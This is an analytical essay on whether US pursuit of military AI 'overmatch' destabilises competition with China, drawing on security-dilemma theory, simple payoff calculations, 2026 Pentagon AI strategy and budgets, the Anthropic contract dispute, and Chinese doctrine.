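# Overmatch doctrines and the stability of military AI competition

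## What overmatch means and how security dilemmas work

Overmatch is the American military's word for an advantage large enough to prevent an enemy's success and to avoid an even fight. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies that aim to autonomous weapons and the software that directs forces. Chinese officials reply that seeking such an advantage endangers stability. The central question is whether seeking a decisive qualitative lead in military AI makes war or accidents more likely, and evidence can at least partly answer it.

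### Overmatch in American doctrine

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) writes the concepts from which the Army plans its future forces. An endnote in TRADOC's *The U.S. Army Operating Concept* (2014) traces the idea of overmatch to a lessons-learned effort at Joint Forces Command in 2005. The document's two definitions of overmatch differ slightly. The main text defines it as using capabilities or tactics "in a way that renders an adversary unable to respond effectively", while the glossary defines it as using them with the intent to keep opposing forces from using "their current or projected equipment or tactics".

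The main text describes overmatch as a result, which an observer could check after a battle, while the glossary describes it as an aim. The word "projected" extends that aim to weapons the opponent has not yet built. An army that plans against projected equipment has to keep improving its own, even if the opponent's stays the same.

Three years later the idea reached national policy. The National Security Strategy (White House, 2017) said that the United States must retain overmatch, meaning capabilities "in sufficient scale to prevent enemy success" and to ensure that Americans would "never be in a fair fight". It criticised an earlier belief that technology could make up for a smaller force, and called for a larger military and readiness for major war as well as innovative weapons. It also tied overmatch to deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that an attack would fail,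 rather than threatening to retaliate afterwards (deterrence by punishment).

The dislike of fair fights came from soldiers. In September 2015, H. R. McMaster, then the general in charge of TRADOC's work on future forces, told an audience that a fair fight in combat "means barely winning", which he called "an ugly proposition" (Leipold, *Innovation, technology keys to Army maintaining 'overmatch'*, 2015). Put that way, the aim of avoiding fair fights is hard to object to, because nobody who sends people into battle wants even odds.

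The objection concerns how the other side responds, and the doctrine's supporters expected a response. McMaster expected opponents to evade American strengths by dispersing and hiding, to disrupt them with electronic warfare, and to copy them. TRADOC told the Army to develop new capabilities while expecting enemies to "emulate or disrupt" them. The supporters were betting that the United States could stay ahead of these responses.

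The defence writer Michael Klare, quoted in Fair Observer's *Is the Pentagon's "Overmatch" Strategy Matchless?* (2019), objects that overmatch repudiates "reciprocity in international relations". His objection is moral, but it also has a practical basis, since two rivals cannot both have overmatch over each other.

Leads also differ in size, and arguments about overmatch often go wrong by treating different sizes as the same. A modest edge improves a state's odds but leaves the outcome open. James Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, meant something like this when he told Congress in 2018 that the American "competitive edge" had eroded. Overmatch is a larger lead, one that leaves an opponent unable to reach its goals by fighting. A still larger lead would let a state disarm a rival by destroying its means of retaliation, above all its nuclear forces, before the rival used them. Strategists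 call attacks on an opponent's forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. They call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike a second-strike capability.

As officially stated, overmatch does not aim to disarm rivals. The White House wrote in 2017 that the United States "does not need to match the nuclear arsenals of other powers", and it proposed talks to reduce nuclear risks. But sensors and software that can find a tank under trees may also help to find a mobile missile launcher, and a rival government has to plan for what the equipment can do.

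### One target, from detection to strike

The argument is mostly about two kinds of AI system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A battle management system is software that gathers sensor data, proposes targets and actions, and passes orders to forces.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over an air-defence launcher on a truck beside a coastal road. Recognition software compares the image with its training examples and attaches a label and a degree of confidence, such as "probably a launcher, possibly a fuel truck". The battle management software then checks whether a radar satellite or a radio intercept points to the same object, so that one launcher does not appear on the map as three. It ranks the launcher against other targets and works out which units could hit it, given their range, their remaining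 missiles, the flight time and the positions of nearby friendly troops and civilians. A commander sees a short list of options and picks one, rejects them all or asks for another look. If the commander approves an option, the software sends the order and coordinates to the firing unit, and the drone then checks whether the missile hit.

With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes earlier, before anyone has seen the specific target. The commander approves an area, a type of target and a time limit, and then launches the weapon. It flies to the area, finds an object that fits the description and attacks it. Such weapons appeal to militaries because an enemy cannot stop them by jamming the radio link.

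Parts of this were in the Army's plans well before the current wave of AI. In 2014, TRADOC wanted drones with aided target recognition, tools to help leaders make rapid decisions, and robots to help "maintain overmatch".

Speed and error are two reasons such systems affect stability. If one army gets from detection to strike in minutes and its opponent needs hours, the slower side may lose its launcher before it can fire. Recognition software can also mislabel a truck, and a commander with dozens of proposals to review may not catch the mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) connects such lapses with automation bias, in which people who believe a machine is reliable become less likely to look for its mistakes. He expects overconfidence early in a technology's life, when its reputation is better than its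 performance.

### The security dilemma

The usual explanation for why a peaceful rival would respond to American overmatch is the security dilemma, which got its name from John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them, so each must worry about attack. To escape the power of the others, each acquires more power of its own, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition keeps going even if none of them wants conquest. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

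In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asked when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have such a purely defensive option. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half correct. Germany's navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the Germans also knew that their colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to the British fleet.

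Jervis had earlier set out two opposed accounts of how such rivalries lead to war. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarises them. In the spiral model, a government punishes or threatens a rival, believing this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival is frightened or offended and becomes more aggressive. The first government concludes that it was too mild and makes harsher threats, until a minor difference has grown into a confrontation. In the deterrence model, a government makes the mistake of conceding something to a rival, which takes this as weakness and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it, pushes too far and starts a war. The remedy is conciliation in the spiral model and firmness from the beginning in the deterrence model.

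Leaders can err by overlooking the security dilemma or by giving it too much weight. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis quotes the exchange as a failure of empathy. An official who is sure that his country's arms threaten only aggressors will take every objection as proof of aggression. But Jervis also argued that British leaders in the 1930s "helped destroy Europe" because their sensitivity to the security dilemma led them to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

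Spirals can occur without misperception. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and distinguish these from "tragic" spirals, which stem from security competition itself. The distinction matters in practice because better explanations of American intentions might calm a rival who has misread them, but would do little for one who has read them correctly and still worries about the next administration.

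The right remedy depends on what the rival wants. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), by the political scientist Charles Glaser, calls states "greedy" if they would expand for reasons other than security. Against a greedy state, as Glaser explains in *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard advice is to deter it by building up military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening the adversary. That advice would support pursuing overmatch. Against an insecure state, the same measures can produce the hostility they were meant to prevent, and Glaser says only that the solution "is not so simple".

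A rival government can be both greedy and afraid. It might covet an island and also fear for its nuclear deterrent, and a policy that discourages the greed can worsen the fear. Randall Schweller, whom Glaser's 1997 article cites as a dissenter, holds that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state is present. Glaser disagrees, and seems right on this point because motives can be mixed. Uncertainty about a rival's motives doesn't justify assuming the worst either, because, as Glaser argues, worst-case assumptions can support policies that are too competitive.

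### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis identified two variables that determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory or to defend one's own. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. If they can, a government can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and it gets some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

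| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may have to attack to be safe | A milder dilemma: peaceful states may still find compatible policies |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most periods of history most resembled the milder dilemma at the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, though largely because its leaders believed that attack would win quickly, a belief that trenches and machine guns proved wrong. His nuclear example of the doubly stable world had both sides relying on missile submarines, neither able to find the other's, and nobody taking limited nuclear war seriously. Such submarines can retaliate but are poor weapons against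 one another, so each side could add to its fleet without endangering the other's.

Military AI does badly on the second variable because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. Software that finds targets for an army defending a beach can also find them for an army landing on it, and an outsider can learn little about a drone's code from photographs of the drone. On the first variable, nobody yet knows whether military AI favours offence or defence, and an example in Jervis's article suggests it may take time to find out. According to early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the primacy of the defence. Further study cast doubt on that, and Jervis could still reach no firm judgement five years after the war.

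Jervis was clearer about what happens when one state makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than the rest. Its security then "provides a base from which it can exploit others", so more vulnerable states grow apprehensive and arm. This is the closest the classic theory comes to a prediction about overmatch. But Jervis also argued that states with a wide margin of safety can wait and need not react to every ambiguous sign of threat. Overmatch may therefore make the stronger state calmer while making its rival more nervous.

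### A worked example

A small calculation shows how fear alone can produce an arms race. Two governments each decide whether to build a new class of AI-enabled weapon without knowing what the other will decide. The numbers in the table represent how well each outcome serves the government making the choice, and they are the same for its rival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
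| **Build** | 2 | 1 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best. Jervis took this ordering from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters who all stay at their posts eat well, but a hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Even so, a government that expects its rival to build will build as well, because its payoff is 1 if both build and 0 if only the rival does.

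Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint yields 3 if the rival also restrains and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* on average. Building yields 2 if the rival restrains and 1 if it builds, for an average of 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2, so a state has to trust that its rival is more likely than not to restrain.

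If the payoff for being the only one to hold back falls from 0 to −2, restraint is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. That exceeds 1 + *p* only when *p* is above 3/4.

If two governments each put the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent, then under the original numbers restraint has an expected value of 1.8 and building 1.6, so both hold back and get 3 each. Under the new numbers restraint is worth 1.0 and building still 1.6, so both build and get 1 each. Neither government has become more aggressive or less trusting. The only change is that a government now loses more if it holds back while the other builds.

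Overmatch increases the loss a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not. An adversary "unable to respond effectively", in TRADOC's phrase, has suffered something like the −2 payoff. The more complete the advantage one side seems likely to gain, the more assurance a rival motivated only by fear needs before it can hold back. Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. He also described an American dispute over how large this loss would be. Opponents of a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

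If a greedy government valued building alone at 4, building would yield 1 + 3*p* on average, which is more than the 3*p* from not building at every level of trust. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a government that plays once should always build. Glaser adds that even a state that wants only security can acquire these preferences when it faces a greedy rival, because expanding at the rival's expense would make it safer.

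The example shows that two governments can race even though both would rather not. Its numbers are invented, so it cannot show that any actual pair of governments is in this position. It also leaves out that arms programmes run for years, during which each side watches the other. Jervis argued that inspections, and breaking one large bargain into many small ones, let each side check on the other and limit the damage from a betrayal. These measures help less when the important change is a software update. The table also leaves out accidents, so a weapon that fails or hits the wrong target counts the same as one that works.

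Real officials may not consider every outcome in the table. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but not if neither did. Two railways would cancel each other out and waste money, but a lone Russian railway would leave Britain much worse off, so the author recommended building.

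### Stability, and the effects to look for

Jervis split the question of offensive advantage into two parts, which correspond to two kinds of stability. The first part is whether a government must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset a dollar of its rival's offensive forces. If it can spend less, each reaction is smaller than the action that provoked it. One side adds ten units, the other answers with eight, the first with about six, and the buildup dies away. If each side has to answer ten with twelve, the buildup grows. The corresponding kind of stability is arms-race stability, in which neither side has a strong reason to expand its forces or build them faster in response to the other.

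The second part is crisis stability, which concerns whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces that already exist. It holds when neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Horowitz describes strategic stability in similar terms, adding that war is still possible in a stable situation but should begin only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

Rivals can be in an arms race without having an incentive to strike first, and the reverse is also possible. Two countries with well-hidden submarines could spend heavily against each other for decades without either gaining by shooting first. If they relied instead on a few exposed bombers, they might spend little but be in great danger in every crisis. Jervis thought the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on vulnerable forces, would have been even more dangerous if leaders had understood their own position.

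Writers on the subject often blur two kinds of first strike. A preemptive war is launched in the belief that the other side is about to attack, within days or hours. A preventive war is launched in the belief that the balance of power will get worse later, which may take years. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", yet he also said that no government which regards war as inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. A growing American lead in military AI could give a rival a preventive motive to fight before the gap widens, and a shrinking lead could give the United States a preventive motive too. Neither change would by itself create a preemptive motive, which depends on how much of each side's forces could survive a surprise attack.

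If pursuing overmatch is dangerous, the danger should be visible in how rivals arm, behave in crises and prepare their weapons for use.

**Counter-racing** is a state's military build-up in response to a rival's, whether it copies the rival's build-up or counters it. Identifying it requires evidence that one build-up caused the other. The White House wrote in 2017 that adversaries had studied the American way of war and invested in ways to target its strengths, which is consistent with counter-racing. But a rising power buys new weapons for many reasons, and growth that would have happened anyway does not count as counter-racing.

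**Fear of a first strike** would be visible in forces on higher alert, launch authority delegated to lower commanders or machines, and leaders mistaking an exercise for the start of an attack. Horowitz expects confidence in second-strike forces to matter most, because a nuclear-armed state has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI when it is surer that it could retaliate. He concedes that AI has entered nuclear forces too recently for anyone to test this claim empirically.

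**Weaker testing** can occur even if the rival does nothing hostile. Operational testing means trying a weapon under realistic conditions with its intended users to see whether it would work in combat. To an official who fears falling behind, a year of tests can look like unilateral restraint. In 2017, the White House wanted to remove "bureaucratic impediments to innovation" and field new capabilities rapidly. Such haste is not reckless in itself, because slow procurement also leaves soldiers with bad equipment, but it becomes dangerous when a military fields a weapon before its own people know how it fails.

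## What the United States and China now plan for military AI

The United States has published its plans for military AI in some detail. China has published much less, so outsiders infer its programme from Party speeches, military journals, tenders and parades.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent the Pentagon's leaders a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). A presidential order in September 2025 had made "Department of War" a secondary name for the Defense Department. Hegseth aims to achieve "Military AI Dominance" by making the department an "AI-first" force. He wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", but he named no opponent in the unclassified text.

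The word overmatch appears once, in a paragraph about software design. Hegseth wrote that in the "AI arms race" the military needs systems whose parts it can replace as fast as commercial firms replace theirs, "to maintain overmatch". This kind of lead depends more on how fast the military can improve its weapons than on the weapons it already has. Suppose one company makes a drone's recognition software and another makes its flight controls. If the two connect through open interfaces, the military can install better recognition software as soon as somebody sells it, without waiting for the drone's manufacturer.

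Hegseth also started seven "Pace-Setting Projects", three of which concern fighting. Each project has a single accountable leader and monthly progress reports, and had six months to produce a first demonstration.

Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies. They compete to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", test them, and expand the ones that work. The phrase "and against" means that units have to learn to survive a drone swarm as well as use one. Hegseth gave no numbers or weapon types.

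**Agent Network** is the project closest to a battle management system. It develops AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from detection to strike, as in the earlier example of the launcher beside a coastal road. Hegseth did not specify which steps a person must take.

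**Ender's Foundry** builds simulations. Hegseth wanted feedback loops linking simulation with development and operations. Presumably, developers would revise software when a tactic fails in the simulator, and update the simulator when something unexpected happens in the field. The name appears to come from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy commands a fleet in a real war that he thinks is a simulation.

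Two further projects deal with intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant would move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth did not explain the phrase, but it appears to mean that the military would put pressure on an opponent and measure the response. This could directly affect crisis stability, because the opponent would be interpreting the pressure too. The remaining projects are for office work. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates administrative tasks.

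In the strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for vendors' newest models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use for the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developers intend, and which officials also use for agreement among offices. It is therefore unclear whether he was accepting the risk of AI that does not fully pursue its intended goals, which would be a striking thing for a defence secretary to put in writing, or making an ordinary complaint about slow coordination.

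In the last major order, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models, and these can forbid uses that the law allows. Under the new language, the law still applies, but the government rather than the supplier decides whether to set further limits.

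### Taiwan and the June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published two months before Hegseth's memorandum, makes it a priority to deter a conflict over Taiwan, "ideally by preserving military overmatch".

"Ideally" implies a fallback, which the White House gives in the same passage. The United States will build a military able to deny aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and its allies must do much more to help. Denial requires less than overmatch, because a defender can take heavy losses in an even battle and still stop an invasion. The White House was also unsure how large the American lead is. It wanted to "restore" a favourable military balance in the region on one page and to preserve overmatch on the next.

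Other official language is even more modest. The White House rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination". The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) describes the goal in Asia as a balance of power that prevents Chinese dominance, to be secured "Through Strength, Not Confrontation". A Chinese planner who reads these documents together will find four aims that require leads of quite different sizes: a balance of power, a denial defence, overmatch and dominance.

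Trump then extended the aim from the military to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and twice uses the word "overmatch". It replaces a Biden administration memorandum of October 2024. By 24 June, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from China's Fudan University, had discussed the new memorandum alongside an executive order on AI that Trump had signed three days earlier.

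Trump arranged the policy under four headings:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should take commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers and fit it to its purpose, building their own only where security or the mission demands it.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company may keep the ability to disable or degrade one that troops depend on.
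- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for compliance.

The June text defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An officer who watches a drone swarm on a screen and can call it back would meet that definition, even without approving any single strike. The accountability heading concerns Americans' civil liberties and covers the use of force only through general references to law, policy and the chain of command. Still, the June text is more careful than Hegseth's. It orders research into reliability and steerability, and it accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", which implies that the US government thinks such oversight matters.

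How the policy works will depend largely on later rules, some in a classified annex. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

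### What the money would buy, and what Congress did

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times what the group had received the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this little-known office had received $225.9 million and works with special operations forces to test and evaluate systems. It replaced Replicator, a Biden-era program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, which had delivered only hundreds by then. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), acting comptroller Jules Hurst calls the group a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integrating it.

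The headline figure overstates the purchase of weapons. The Department of War put $53.6 billion of the money under the name "Drone Dominance" and described the part for autonomous systems as a multi-year investment. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks the sum down:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
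| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would go to buying unmanned systems, and more than a quarter would go to countering those of others. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion elsewhere in the budget for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including drones that fly alongside crewed fighters.

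The Department of War's request for AI itself was slightly larger, at $58.5 billion, including the network that is to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. Of this, $46.0 billion would build an "AI Arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure. A much smaller sum, $2.3 billion, would go to the software closest to combat: the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps staff find targets, and the Joint Fires Network, which connects those who detect a target with those who can hit it.

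Nearly all the money requested for drones and computing depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, without votes from the opposition. Congress normally funds the military through annual appropriations, but the Pentagon placed $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion request in the reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $53.6 billion of the autonomous warfare request under reconciliation and $1.0 billion under the ordinary budget.

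The Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee approved the $1.0 billion in June, and the full House approved it in the defence authorisation bill that it passed in July. The Senate committee also added a section that would restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon submitted reports required by earlier laws. The $1.0 billion covered the whole ordinary request and was more than four times the previous year's budget, but it was under 2 per cent of the total the Pentagon wanted.

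The rest was in doubt by June, when the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins questioned whether another reconciliation bill with defence money could pass (Insinna (2026), in *'Not an option'*). Three days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of giving up some "exquisite weapons" to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the bill failed (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation. This is probably largely the same money as the $53.6 billion, which the Congressional Research Service lists as reconciliation money, although Oliverio treats the two sums as separate.

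After the November elections, the bet appeared to have failed. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged a reconciliation bill "likely off the table" and reported that the presumed next chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap. On 18 November the sitting chairman, Republican Mike Rogers, ruled out the $350 billion (The Hill, *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’*, 2026).

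Senate appropriators have since tried to save part of the plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, includes an additional $3 billion in regular appropriations for the group, spread across the services. If that comes on top of the first $1 billion, the group would get about 7 per cent of the original request, which would still be nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. Military AI is growing very fast in the United States, but much more slowly than the Pentagon announced in April.

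### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule led to a dispute with Anthropic within weeks. The company already supplied its Claude models for classified work, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful missions the military carries out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

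The talks broke down on 27 February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

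In June, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy, though he named no company. The White House now directs agencies to end contracts with firms that show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, even if those firms are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as operations or testing.

The dispute exposes a conflict between Hegseth's orders to get the newest models within 30 days and to get them without the supplier's restrictions. Both orders can be carried out in full only if every leading laboratory agrees to drop its restrictions. With the waivers, the government admits that it may sometimes need a model from a laboratory that does not agree. The strategy counts private innovation among America's "core asymmetric advantages", so it also depends on private companies that can refuse the government's terms.

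### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military theorists distinguish three forms of modern war. Engines and armour decide mechanised war, and networks and precision weapons decide informatised war. In intelligentised war, which they expect next, AI shapes command, weapons and logistics. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in October 2022 that the military should speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is pursuing all three forms at once because parts of it are still completing the earlier two.

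In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation found that Chinese military authors treat war as a contest between "operational systems" and aim to paralyse the opponent's system rather than destroy its forces one by one. He identified four targets for disruption: the flow of information, the system's essential elements, the structure that connects them, and the system's tempo.

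An American carrier group near Taiwan shows how this might work. The carrier depends on satellites, radar aircraft, data links, refuelling planes and a headquarters that coordinates them, so China could leave it afloat but of little use by attacking that support. Jamming the data links would interrupt the flow of information, shooting down the radar aircraft would remove an essential element, and a missile strike on the headquarters would break the structure that joins the parts together. Even delaying each step by a few minutes could be enough, because the carrier's aircraft would then be aiming at where the Chinese ships used to be.

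AI would help with the hardest part, finding the few connections that matter before they change. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe "multi-domain precision warfare," in which the PLA would use big data and AI to identify weak points in the American system and strike them with forces from several domains at once. Agent Network is an obvious target for such a plan. The more an American commander relies on software to match sensors with weapons, the more an opponent gains by corrupting its data or cutting its connections.

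### What the Chinese military is buying

Public tenders give the best view of Chinese demand for military AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and research institutes were among the biggest winners, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract were firms with no declared state ownership. China, like the United States, is drawing on its commercial AI sector. However, the notices leave out classified purchases, and a contract for a targeting system does not prove that the system works.

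Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said they had used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would need 48 hours. The speed is plausible, but a simulation cannot establish whether the assessments were good.

At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large underwater drones, four-legged robots and lasers for use against drones. The parade is good evidence that China can build the vehicles but weak evidence about their software, because a drone carried on a lorry needs no autonomy. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, a judgement about China's whole force rather than AI in particular.

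Chinese specialists have been less confident about military AI than China's military parades suggest. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 64 Chinese-language articles from 2016 to 2022 and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and sensors, and systems that commanders could not trust. AI models released since those articles were written may have eased some of the technical worries, but they help less with the shortage of combat data, which exists because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

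Russia, by contrast, has plenty of combat experience but a small AI industry. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia's relevance here comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone with an onboard computer, built around an American Nvidia chip, that uses AI to search for and select its own targets. Russia set up a separate branch for unmanned forces the same year. This suggests that a state can field useful autonomous weapons without leading in AI, especially where jamming makes remote control unreliable.

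### The two programmes compared

American and Chinese planners both want AI to help them understand a battle and act before the other side can. American leaders write openly of dominance and overmatch, often against adversaries in general, while Chinese doctrine focuses on how to make a strong opponent's sophisticated network fail. This difference in tone is weak evidence about intentions, because paralysing an enemy's command system would count as overmatch under TRADOC's definition.

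Neither government has ruled out autonomous weapons. Hegseth's memorandum does not require human control of weapons, though it did not repeal the existing directive, and Trump's includes the general requirement that systems be controllable. China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover hardly any. Among other features, such a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once started. China's Communist Party guards its control of the army closely, so it has its own reason to keep people in charge. That concern for control may make Chinese leaders slower to hand decisions to machines, or lead them to prefer software at headquarters to independent judgement by junior officers.

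Both countries' ambitions far exceed their equipment. In October 2026, Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones within the year and millions later. The firmest plan behind such numbers was a US Army programme announced in December 2025. It would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each, with tens of thousands due in 2026 (Oliverio). These are mostly simple weapons, and the public figures do not show how many can find a target by themselves. The gap is easier to measure in the United States, where budgets, committee votes and missed deadlines are public. Outsiders can count China's tenders and the vehicles in its parades, but not the units that have trained with this equipment.

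## The case that military superiority keeps the peace

Defenders of overmatch usually argue that it prevents wars. The White House made "Peace Through Strength" a principle of its 2025 strategy because it considers strength "the best deterrent". It added that parties who respect American strength often seek American help and are open to American efforts to settle conflicts. It concluded that the United States must "field the world's most capable military".

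The argument assumes that a government attacks when it expects to win with losses it can accept. If it sees that its opponent has a large lead, it expects to lose or to suffer too much in winning. On this reasoning, a large lead prevents wars that an even balance would encourage. Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, describes the defender's task as making the direct losses from aggression look prohibitive and convincing a potential attacker that it cannot achieve its goals.

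On this view, an even balance is dangerous because generals on both sides can promise their leaders a victory. When one side is clearly stronger, only its generals can make that promise, and supporters of American overmatch trust the United States not to start a war.

### An attack on Taiwan as a bet

Suppose Chinese leaders value control of Taiwan at 100. A war would bring losses of 30 in ships, trade and lives whatever the outcome, and a failed invasion would add losses of 40, mostly from damage to the Communist Party's authority at home. Leaving things as they are is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of success, attacking is worth 100*p* − 30 − 40(1 − *p*), or 140*p* − 70, which is above zero only when *p* is above 1/2.

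In a roughly even fight, Chinese commanders might put *p* at 0.6. Attacking is then worth 14, so the leaders attack. If American drones and targeting software could sink most of the landing fleet, *p* might fall to 0.2, and attacking would be worth −42. A lead can also make the war more harmful to China even if it wins. If that harm were 50 instead of 30, *p* would have to exceed about 0.64 before an attack made sense.

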